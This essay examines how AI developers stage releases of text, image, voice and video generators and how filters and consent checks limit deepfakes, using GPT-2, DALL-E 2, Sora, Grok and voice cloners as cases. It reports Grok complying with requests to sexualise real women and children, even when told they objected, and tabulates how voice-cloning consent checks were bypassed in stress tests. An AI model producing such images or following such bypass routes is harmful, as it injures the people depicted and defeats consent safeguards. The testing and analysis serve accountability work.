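The developer still decides who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a study of large general-purpose models, noted that auditors might seem to risk losing their access if they share unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the auditors. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, though it published their unwelcome findings about propaganda.

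The norm caught on only partly. Hugging Face and the group behind GROVER also held back their larger models, and the software company Salesforce published an analysis of social risks along with its own text generator. But many academics disliked the idea from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that language researchers commonly complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The norm also depended on developers knowing one another's plans, and OpenAI mostly could not find out how far others had got in replicating its model. Four years later, Solaiman wrote that there was still no standard time frame for staged release, and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI stopped releasing its main models in stages by size and offered GPT-3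 as a hosted service instead.

### Options for synthetic media

OpenAI's schedule was designed for text. In July 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, considered generated pictures, sound and video as well, with voice cloning as their main example. They distinguished three kinds of hazard by the people each one helps:

- A *product hazard* is software that anyone can use immediately. It helps people with little skill or only a weak motive, such as those who deceive others for fun.
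- A *data hazard* is a model, code or detailed information that somebody with technical skill can turn into a harmful tool.
- An *attention hazard* is publicity that gives abusers an idea, for example that a cloned voice could help with fraud.

Reducing one hazard can increase another. A public warning about cloned voices may persuade phone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake, but it may also give fraudsters the idea of cloning a voice. OpenAI probably created this kind of attention hazard with GPT-2. It attributed forum discussion of misuse to media coverage of the February announcement, and its decision to withhold the model was a large part of that coverage.

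Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted developers to stop treating release as a choice between open and closed. A developer can decide separately what to release, when, and to whom:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| What | A working system, a trained model, source code, training data, or only a paper |
| When | Immediately, on a fixed date, after regular reviews, after an outside event such as a rival's release, or in steps of increasing power |
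| To whom | Everyone, approved applicants, audited organisations, or a trusted circle of researchers |

Releasing a working system creates a product hazard, because more people can abuse it than could abuse code or a paper alone. The researchers behind Face2Face, a program that transfers one person's facial expressions to another person in a video, described their method but did not release the code. Three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which Ovadya and Whittlestone thought made harmful use much less likely.

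They warned of an *access ratchet*, in which withdrawing an easy tool after it has spread and abusers have found it worthwhile is much harder than delaying its release would have been. They also described a "conflation problem", in which honest research pursues the same thing an abuser wants. For example, a shared interface for voice cloning gives dubbing studios and fraudsters the same gains in realism. Releasing smaller versions of such a tool first only delays both uses. Dividing the release by feature or by user is more likely to separate them.

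Ovadya and Whittlestone said developers would also need a "release rubric" for deciding when each option is appropriate, but they did not write one. They asked specialists to map the risks first. In the meantime, each developer had to rely on its own judgment.

### Faces in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI staged the release of its image generator, DALL-E 2, by limiting both who could use it and what they could do with it. In April 2022 OpenAI opened the tool to a small group, with measures to stop it from producing realistic faces of real people, and asked these users not to share any realistic faces. By the summer they could share realistic faces of invented people. In July OpenAI invited a million people from its waiting list, but the system still rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and requests for images of public figures.

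These rules blocked many harmless uses. Users couldn't try a new hairstyle on a photo of themselves or replace the background of a family picture. The rule on uploads applied whether or not the person in the photo had agreed, so it stopped honest users as well as abusers.

Stability AI also began releasing Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked and disrupted the plan before the company released them publicly on 22 August 2022. Solaiman concluded that developers need to prevent leaks during a staged release. Users who had the weights on their own computers could edit any face they liked, and no company could later withdraw the feature.

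About four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, OpenAI let DALL-E 2 users edit uploaded photos of faces again, if the people in them had consented. It dropped the waiting list before the end of September. OpenAI credited better safeguards against deepfakes, and it had five months of requests to learn from. But it didn't publish a threshold that the new safeguards had met, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it acted because the safeguards had improved enough, because of pressure from a competitor, or both. Once Stable Diffusion was available, opening DALL-E 2 certainly added less risk, at least from people who could install a model themselves.

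### Voices

When Meta announced its voice generator Voicebox in June 2023, it published a paper and recordings but kept the model and code private because of the risk of misuse. It gave no date or condition for releasing them. Meta said that Voicebox could match a voice from a two-second sample, and described a classifier that could recognise the model's output. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, Meta avoided the product hazard but accepted some data hazard and attention hazard.

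OpenAI's Voice Engine can copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, and the company released it one use at a time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company first used it in September 2023 for ChatGPT's spoken replies, with the voices of professional actors. In November it let developers use six preset voices, also recorded by actors. Neither service let customers copy a voice. OpenAI previewed voice copying in March 2024 with a small group of testers.

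According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024), the testers had to follow three main rules: get explicit consent from anyone they imitated, tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also put a watermark in the audio. Jeff Harris of OpenAI told TechCrunch that the company wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and have "mitigations in place for that". OpenAI set no release date, but it used the preview to urge banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

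Other companies were already selling the function. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention Lyrebird, which offered voice cloning in 2019 and made users read particular phrases aloud so that they couldn't upload somebody else's recording. The start-up ElevenLabs opened a cloning service to the public in January 2023, five months before Meta announced Voicebox. The robocalls that imitated President Biden went out in January 2024, when both Voicebox and Voice Engine's cloning function were closed to the public. Meta's and OpenAI's restraint may have kept fraudsters from getting a better or cheaper tool, but they could still clone voices with other companies' tools.

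More than two years after the preview, OpenAI still hasn't opened voice cloning to everyone. Its current guide for developers, which does not mention Voice Engine by name, describes two ways to create a custom voice. Any customer can describe a voice in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent, although the rules forbid asking for a named person's voice. Copying a voice from a recording requires approval through the sales team and a separate recording in which the speaker consents. A company that only wants a pleasant voice for its help line can have one without access to cloning, the function that fraudsters want. Much of the demand for cloning tools probably comes from people who don't need to copy anyone's voice, so restricting only cloning burdens honest users less than banning all custom voices would.

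The voice case also shows how long a partial release can last. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and intended to publish everything unless something went wrong, but for voice cloning the restricted release has become the product.

### Real people in ChatGPT and Sora

OpenAI has loosened and tightened its rules on pictures and videos of real people several times since 2024. When it released its video generator Sora in December 2024, it let only a subset of users upload pictures of people. Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, explained this limit in a reply to senators about intimate images made without consent.

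In March 2025 OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) warned at launch that abilities earlier generators lacked, including new ways of transforming an uploaded image, brought new risks. But it dropped its rule against depicting public figures and let them opt out instead. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a flood of pictures of public figures within weeks, and suspected that politicians either had chosen not to opt out or did not know they could.

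An opt-out makes the person depicted responsible for preventing misuse. This is tolerable for a president with a large staff, and satire of presidents is worth protecting. It works less well for people who have never heard of the tool. OpenAI kept a stricter rule for altering existing pictures. In July 2025, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit images or videos of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Under these rules, a cartoonist could ask ChatGPT for an invented scene with a minister in it but could not edit the minister's press photo without the minister's consent.

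OpenAI took a similar approach with the second version of Sora in autumn 2025, letting users make videos of real people and leaving celebrities to opt out, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston*. Users also made videos of dead people, who can't opt out, including Robin Williams, Tupac Shakur and the children's television host Fred Rogers. OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after what it called "disrespectful depictions". By 20 October 2025, it had issued new policies in response to complaints from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies, according to MPR News (2025).

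OpenAI learned what would go wrong with Sora 2 only after releasing it. Because it hosted the model, it could change the rules within weeks, which Stability AI couldn't have done for Stable Diffusion. But the people in the videos bore the harm, and those who got the rules changed had unions, agents and lawyers, unlike a schoolgirl whose classmates put her in a video.

On 23 March 2026 OpenAI loosened Sora's rules again. Under OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could turn photos of family and friends into videos if they stated that everyone pictured had consented. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, with extra checks on pictures of children, and watermarked any of the videos that users shared.

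The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, for commercial reasons. It told CBS News that it wanted to focus its work and that demand for computing power was growing (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) gave the same explanation and pointed to competition from Anthropic and Google. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reported that the company had also abandoned its plans for video in ChatGPT. The app and website closed on 26 April, 34 days after the new rule on family photos, ending about 16 months of decisions about who could appear in a Sora video. OpenAI scheduled the developer service to end on 24 September.

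ChatGPT's image generator, in contrast, has kept growing. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced a version that better preserves the people and objects in a user's photos. Users were then making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. The improvement helps users who want to restyle a portrait, but also those who want a convincing fake of somebody else. OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that, without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes.

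OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, set the general rule that users may not use a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule therefore seems to require permission for a realistic fake but not for an obvious caricature. A separate rule forbids intimate content made without consent, even if nobody would mistake it for a real photograph.

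OpenAI enforces these rules partly with filters that check the request, any uploaded picture and the generated image. It tested them with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the main Images 2.5 model, 1.09% of these prompts produced a forbidden image that the filters missed, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. For sexual images, the figure fell from 2.07% to 0.52%. These percentages are consistent with a drop from four images to one in a set of 193 prompts. OpenAI notes that none of the reductions was statistically significant.

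Outside testers have been more critical. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that in 80% of cases OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about candidates in the American midterm elections (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). In December it reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders (*Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, 2026).

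OpenAI's own figure for political prompts is 0.35%. Both results can be correct because OpenAI counted images that broke its policy, while NewsGuard counted images that conveyed a false claim. In OpenAI's test, about 90% of the political prompts led to an image that its grader considered safe, though some such images might still mislead a voter.

### Did anyone name a test in advance?

A staged release can lead a developer to stop only if some finding would count against release. The table compares what each developer was waiting for with what happened.

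| Feature | What the developer held back | Condition for release | What people learned | What changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Three larger versions, for up to nine months | More research, with no threshold | Readers believed the text; detectors were too weak; little misuse was visible | Little misuse, a small gain in credibility |
| DALL-E 2 | Realistic faces of real people and edits to uploaded faces | Better safeguards, with no threshold | How users tried to misuse the tool | Better safeguards, according to OpenAI; a rival was already open |
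| Stable Diffusion | The weights, for a few weeks | The end of a short hosted stage | That weights can leak | A leak, then the planned release |
| Voicebox | The model and code | None | That a classifier could recognise its output | Meta kept it closed |
| Voice Engine | Copying a customer's chosen voice | Understanding the dangers and having mitigations | Which uses need no copying | OpenAI now sells cloning to approved customers |
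| Public figures in ChatGPT | Their likenesses, until March 2025 | None | Few politicians opted out | OpenAI wanted to allow more creative freedom |
| Uploads of people to Sora | Access for most users, until March 2026 | Stronger safeguards, with no threshold | Celebrities and bereaved families objected to fakes | Stronger safeguards; a month later Sora closed to save computing power |

None of these developers appears to have stated publicly, before a release, what measurable result would lead it to withhold the feature. OpenAI came closest with GPT-2. In August 2019 it wrote that it planned to release the largest version within months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version "could change this". It did not specify how much misuse or what kind of finding would change the plan. When the Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could retrain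 the model for propaganda, OpenAI published the result and released the largest version.

OpenAI had also written that a useful detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one it had in November was about 95% accurate. If it had made 99.9% a condition of release, it would have had to withhold the largest version or explain why it was releasing it anyway. Withholding it might have been a mistake, since replicas were already available and GPT-2 turned out to attract few abusers.

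OpenAI does set thresholds in advance for other dangers. Its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and the company applies it to image generators too. Before releasing the previous version of its image generator, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check whether pictures such as diagrams could help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert found that a few could, so OpenAI added filters for biological risks, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The framework has no comparable threshold for copying real people, although OpenAI lists deepfakes as the new risk in both versions of the image generator.

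OpenAI could argue that the framework is for severe harm, and that one fake photo is far less serious than a biological weapon. It could also say that no laboratory test can establish whether the person in a photo agreed, but a test doesn't have to settle every case. A developer could announce that it will keep photo editing closed if testers can undress the person in a clothed photograph more than a stated number of times in 1,000 attempts. It would also have to limit how many innocent edits the filters may block, because a tool that refuses everything would pass the first part. OpenAI's published tests for Images 2.5 use only prompts that it designed to break the rules, so they don't measure how often the filters block innocent edits.

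The developer would also have to choose the measure before seeing the results, because afterwards it can pick one that the model passes. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in an ordinary mode and in a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws. The filters missed 27 of 685 forbidden images (3.9%) in ordinary mode and 58 of 464 (12.5%) in thinking mode. A rule that filters must catch 95% of forbidden images would have allowed the first mode and stopped the second. But thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images before filtering, and 99.2% of all its results were safe, compared with 99.1% in ordinary mode.

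Even a low failure rate can mean many victims if enough people use the tool. Suppose one in 100,000 of the 3 billion weekly images is an attempt at a forbidden sexual picture, and these attempts succeed as often as OpenAI's test prompts did. About 620 such pictures would reach users each week at the old failure rate of 2.07%, and about 160 at the new rate of 0.52%.

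## Can filters separate the two uses? The case of Grok's image editor

OpenAI's tests of its image generator measure how many forbidden pictures get past the filters. Filters can also block harmless pictures, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. How many honest users a filter blocks for each abuser it stops depends on the information available to it and on how common abuse is. Both factors mattered in early 2026, when users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted large numbers of sexualised pictures on the social network X.

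### What a filter has to work with

Developers have five main safeguards that act on content rather than on people.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned training data | The developer leaves certain pictures out of the training set | Nothing about any user or request |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline some requests | The conversation and any uploaded picture |
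| Prompt check | A separate program blocks some requests before the model draws anything | Mainly the words of the request |
| Output classifier | A separate program examines the finished picture before the user gets it | The picture and, ideally, the original photo |
| Limit on editing real people | The service refuses some or all edits to photos of people | Whether the photo seems to show a real person, and what the user wants to change |

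In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied whether developers can stop a model from generating sexual images of children by removing all pictures of children from its training data. They found that current detection methods can't remove every picture of a child from a dataset. With image editors, the user supplies the victim's face, so removing faces from the training data does little good, although removing nude pictures might help.

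An output classifier can catch a sexual picture that resulted from an innocent-looking prompt. The system can then withhold the picture or edit it to remove the unsafe content. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a model that edits unsafe pictures that another model has made. Its tests include 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful, which ordinary filters tend to block by mistake.

None of the five safeguards can establish whether the person in the photo agreed.

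### How the share of abuse changes the errors

Suppose people make 1,000,000 edits, 1% of them abusive, and a filter catches 95% of the abusive edits and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter stops 9,500 abusive edits, misses 500 and blocks 9,900 legitimate ones, so about 51% of the edits it blocks are legitimate. The table compares these results with those of the same filter on a service where half the edits are abusive.

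| | 1% of edits abusive | 50% of edits abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive edits stopped | 9,500 | 475,000 |
| Abusive edits missed | 500 | 25,000 |
| Legitimate edits blocked | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Share of blocks that hit legitimate users | 51% | 1% |

A flag from this filter multiplies the odds of abuse by 95 on both services, but the odds start at 1 to 99 on one and at 1 to 1 on the other.

Even on the first service, the filter is worth having if an abusive edit does slightly more harm than a legitimate one does good. Fake nudes easily meet that standard, while unflattering caricatures may not.

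A filter can't separate abusive edits from legitimate ones when a stranger and the woman in the photo send the same swimsuit request, so the example's assumption that it can doesn't always hold.

### Forbidding all sexualised edits of real people

A developer can reject every edit that sexualises a real person, which is the blanket refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor favour for intimate images. The filter then has to determine only whether the photo shows a real person and whether the result would be sexual. Both can be difficult to determine, but the pictures at least contain relevant evidence.

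Abuse may account for 1% of all edits but a much larger share of sexualised edits of real people, so blocking that whole category probably also stops fewer harmless edits for each abusive one.

The honest users who lose out include shoppers choosing swimwear, photographers who edit swimwear pictures, and performers who sell erotic pictures of themselves. Others want to make fun of themselves. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

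The number of harmless users a filter blocks also depends on what the developer counts as sexual. Banning only nudity would leave most of them unaffected, but it would allow pictures that many victims find degrading. If the ban also covered swimwear, it would stop more abuse but block a good deal of fashion work.

### Grok from launch to limits

On 29 December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok's account on X. Users could reply to a photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posted the result publicly in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that abusers previously had to find a tool, obtain a photo, make the picture and publish it somewhere else. Grok combined these steps into one public request.

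Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared his bikini picture. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day through 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Such requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January.

X at first held users responsible. On 3 January its safety team warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content could lose their accounts or face legal consequences, but announced no changes to the tool (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). Around the same time, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" and said urgent fixes were under way (Fatimah, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, 2026). A chatbot writes that account's replies,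 so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's managers thought.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues). The number of images fell significantly, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still undress people in images. A paywall excludes honest users as well as abusers. It may deter abusers more, because a payment can help to identify them, but it does not distinguish abusive requests from harmless ones.

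On 14 January X announced technical limits to stop Grok's account from editing photos of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". TechSpot reported that this applied to subscribers too. X also began to block some image requests by location, according to DW. The limit on edits was close to the blunt rule of forbidding sexualised edits whether or not the person has agreed, but it covered only Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues found that users of Grok's separate app and website could still make sexual images in private.

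### How many of the images were sexual

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over the 11 days starting on 29 December. Using an AI tool, it judged 12,995 of them (65%) to be sexualised. Each sampled image represented about 231 images on X, which gives an estimated total of 3,002,712, the figure reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 images of children, which gives an estimate of 23,338 by the same method. Holyrood reported that 29 of those 101 were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

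Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is less precise, with a sampling error range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition affects the total much more. CCDH counted realistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids, so an ordinary beach picture qualified. It also didn't examine the prompts, so, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains, the estimate doesn't separate edits of real photos from pictures of invented people. The three million images must include some that harmed nobody, but CCDH's data can't show how many.

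Other estimates used different definitions. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Of these people, 81% appeared to be women, which suggests that about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues estimated for sexualised images of women. TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85%.

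Even the lowest of these figures is very high for a general-purpose editor. If a large share of the sexualised images were edits of strangers, Grok in early January was much closer to the service with 50% abuse than to the one with 1%. In that case, even a mediocre filter would have blocked far more abuse than honest use.

### What the limits changed

Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still edited images to put women in some other close-fitting clothes. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the limits protected men less well.

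In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, using invented stories in which the people pictured had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

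On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82%. With so few prompts, the drop could easily be due to chance, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. When asked about the results, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

Harmful requests are usually hard to distinguish from harmless ones, but these prompts said that the person in the photo objected. Honest users have no reason to tell an image editor this, so the wording alone was nearly conclusive evidence of abuse. Grok failed despite this evidence, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly identical prompts.

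Fontana and colleagues ran a much larger study between 19 February and 27 March, when both restrictions were in force. They collected about two million public Grok conversations and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where Grok had fulfilled an explicit request to sexualise a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Leaving out 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the photo reduces the share to 2.94%.

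The model's flags were therefore wrong 42% of the time, although it wrongly flagged only about 2% of the conversations without abuse. This is the same effect as in the invented example, at an abuse rate of 3%. The model may also have missed some abuse. Fontana and colleagues checked only 100 of the roughly 47,400 conversations it had not flagged, so a single miss among them would suggest about 470 missed cases overall.

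CCDH's figure of 65% of images in January isn't comparable with Fontana and colleagues' 3% in March. CCDH counted nearly any picture of a person in revealing clothing, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests to sexualise a real person. They have no comparable data from before the limits, so they can't say whether abuse rose or fell.

Abuse kept recurring throughout the five weeks and exceeded 4% of image conversations on several days. If the paywall worked as X described, the 839 users behind the confirmed cases were all paying subscribers. About a fifth of these users made more than one such request and accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine users accounted for 20% of them. A company that keeps records could use this pattern, but a filter that checks each request separately does not.

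The harm was often apparent only from the whole conversation, including the original photo and the result. Fontana and colleagues want platforms to check all of this before posting a picture. Even after doing so for a sample of 200 conversations, three of the researchers sometimes disagreed over whether a person was real or an image was intimate. A company that forbids all sexualised edits would need software to make the same judgments.

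The study gives a rough idea of how much honest use such a ban would block. If the 57 users who presented themselves as the person in the photo were telling the truth, and nobody else had permission, the ban would stop about 26 abusive edits for every honest one. Both assumptions could be wrong, since users can lie and some people may have agreed to a friend's request. The ratio may also miss people who want revealing pictures of themselves but prefer not to ask in public, and it leaves out non-sexual edits that the filter would block by mistake. Still, the ban would probably affect many more abusers than honest users, at least among people who make such requests publicly.

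In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on a WIRED investigation that found sexualised deepfakes still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the images at the links WIRED had found. Filters on new requests don't remove existing images, so a company also has to search for those.

### Filters in rival tools

The rivals' perfect score in the Reuters tests covers only prompts in which the user admitted that the person had not agreed. WIRED's December 2025 investigation of bikini deepfakes had found that ChatGPT and Gemini can also fail when the user makes no such admission.

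In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in four image editors. They combined 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as a request to improve the quality. Three asked for a safer picture, for example by blurring private details, and three asked for something harmful. Yang and colleagues then repeated the test with Gemini and OpenAI's GPT on 200 ordinary photos.

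| Editor | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked, ordinary photos | Harmless requests blocked, ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 87.1% | 14.0% | 88.8% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT | 81.6% | 11.5% | 68.5% | 0.7% |
| Alibaba's Qwen, hosted | 7.2% | 4.7% | – | – |
| Qwen, run locally | 0% | 0% | – | – |

With the error rates for ordinary photos, 1,000,000 edits of which 1% are abusive would give these results:

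- Gemini would stop 8,880 abusive edits and block 35,640 legitimate ones, so 80% of its blocks would hit honest users.
- GPT would stop 6,850 abusive edits and block 6,930 legitimate ones, so about half of its blocks would hit honest users.

Which filter is better depends on how much worse an abusive edit is than the loss of a legitimate one. Gemini's filter stops 2,030 more abusive edits but also blocks 28,710 more legitimate ones. It is therefore better if an abusive edit does more than about 14 times as much harm as a legitimate edit does good. That seems reasonable for fake nudes, but not for every harmful edit in the test.

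Gemini and GPT relied mainly on the request's wording. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to safe pictures and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones, so the picture made almost no difference. Both models were much more sensitive to sexual pictures. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to the safe pictures in the sexual category and 14.8% of edits to the unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to mature software for detecting nudity. Such software helps less when someone uploads a photo of a clothed person, because the sexual content appears only in the edited image.

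Gemini and GPT also refused about a fifth of the requests to make unsafe pictures safer. Someone trying to blur an intimate picture of herself before showing it to the police could be refused too.

Yang and colleagues tested older and cheaper models than the ones these companies now promote. They recorded whether an editor blocked a request but did not judge the pictures it produced. Their instructions were general enough to fit any picture, so the error rates may be quite different for requests to change a particular person's clothes.

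The two Qwen results come from versions of the same model, so they differ because of what Alibaba adds to its hosted service. People who run the model themselves have no filter unless they add one. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and pictures, likewise found no sign of a working filter in any of the open models it covered. With the commercial models, either a separate program blocked harmful requests or the model refused them in its reply.

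### The investigations

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with accounts of their own, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

On 14 October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) announced that Ofcom had narrowed its inquiry. Ofcom had found that accounts not confirmed as belonging to adults could see some age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside whether X had met its duties to protect children from legal but harmful content. Ofcom is now focusing on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

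Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding against X. It promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's investigation covers X but not all of Grok. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported Ofcom's warning that the law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. It was therefore also harder for Ofcom to regulate Grok's app and website, which the January limits did not cover.

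California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on 16 January to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and EU legislators later banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material.

The British law requires "proportionate measures" to keep users from encountering illegal content. To decide whether X complied, Ofcom may have to judge how much abuse a filter is allowed to miss and how many honest users a company must be willing to block.

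## Checking the person: consent and vetted access

Grok's filters had to rely on prompts and pictures, which rarely show whether the person in a photo agreed. Developers can also ask the person in the picture for consent, or ask users who they are and why they want the tool. Neither check replaces the other, because a user with a verified passport may still be using the tool to undress a classmate in a photo, and an anonymous user may have her friend's full agreement.

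### Four ways to ask for consent

| Method | What the user submits | What the service checks | What a pass proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | A claim to have consent | That someone ticked the box | That the user was willing to make the claim | The user lies |
| Spoken statement | A voice sample, plus a recording of the speaker reading a consent sentence | That the words are right and the two voices match | That someone produced the sentence in that voice | Another voice cloner reads the sentence |
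| Live face recording | A photo, plus a live video of the person in it | That the faces match and the video is live | That the person, or a good fake, faced the camera | A replayed or generated video; pressure on the person |
| Opt-in register | The name of someone who has registered their likeness | That person's settings | That the registered account allows the use | A false registration; a request that avoids the register |

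A consent tick-box hardly changes the odds of abuse, although a false declaration may help a victim in court. A spoken consent statement is better because a stranger can't just download a recording of the right sentence. The service can change the sentence each time to stop people from reusing old recordings, but voice-cloning software can generate any sentence. For faces, the service can ask the person to turn their head or read out random numbers. This defeats a replayed video, but not software that swaps faces in real time.

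The stronger methods also make more work for honest users. Someone restoring a wedding photo might need a recording from every guest. Consent to one use also doesn't cover every other use, since a person who agrees to appear in a friend's birthday video hasn't agreed to appear nude in one.

### Tests of voice-cloning services

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six companies' voice cloners. Its researchers tried to copy a colleague's voice from existing audio. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami gives the details and prices:

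| Service | Safeguard | How to get past it | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box | Tick it | $5 |
| Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick-box | Tick it | Free |
| Resemble AI | Recording in real time | Play a recording from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Make the statement with another cloner | Free |

NBC called Descript's safeguard somewhat effective, while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that it was easy to bypass. Both descriptions are fair, because the consent statement is hard to fake without another voice cloner, but three of the other services offered one for free. How well a company's consent check works therefore depends partly on whether its competitors also check carefully.

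Tracing an abuser afterwards would also have been difficult. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested Speechify again with law students from UCLA, and in July 2026 it announced that it had complained to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). This time Speechify showed users a script to read aloud, but it accepted a recording of different words when the testers played one, according to the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Users could also skip the script by uploading a file, ticking a box and entering a name, which could be anyone's.

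The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. They had Speechify read known scam scripts, including a frightened grandchild's plea for bail money, and the message from the fake Biden robocall. Speechify blocked none of it. The complaint gives one side's case and covers one company, but the test is easy to repeat. Neither test measured how often fraudsters use these services.

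The complaint also says that a user with a false name leaves no digital trail. That seems too strong, because Speechify's cloning now requires a paid plan. The cheapest plan costs $19 a month, billed annually, and a payment of about $228 leaves a record unless the card is stolen.

The federation suggests that voice owners confirm consent from their own accounts. Falsely ticking a consent box would then no longer work, but an abuser could still open an account in the victim's name if the service doesn't check identities.

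### The likeness register in Sora 2

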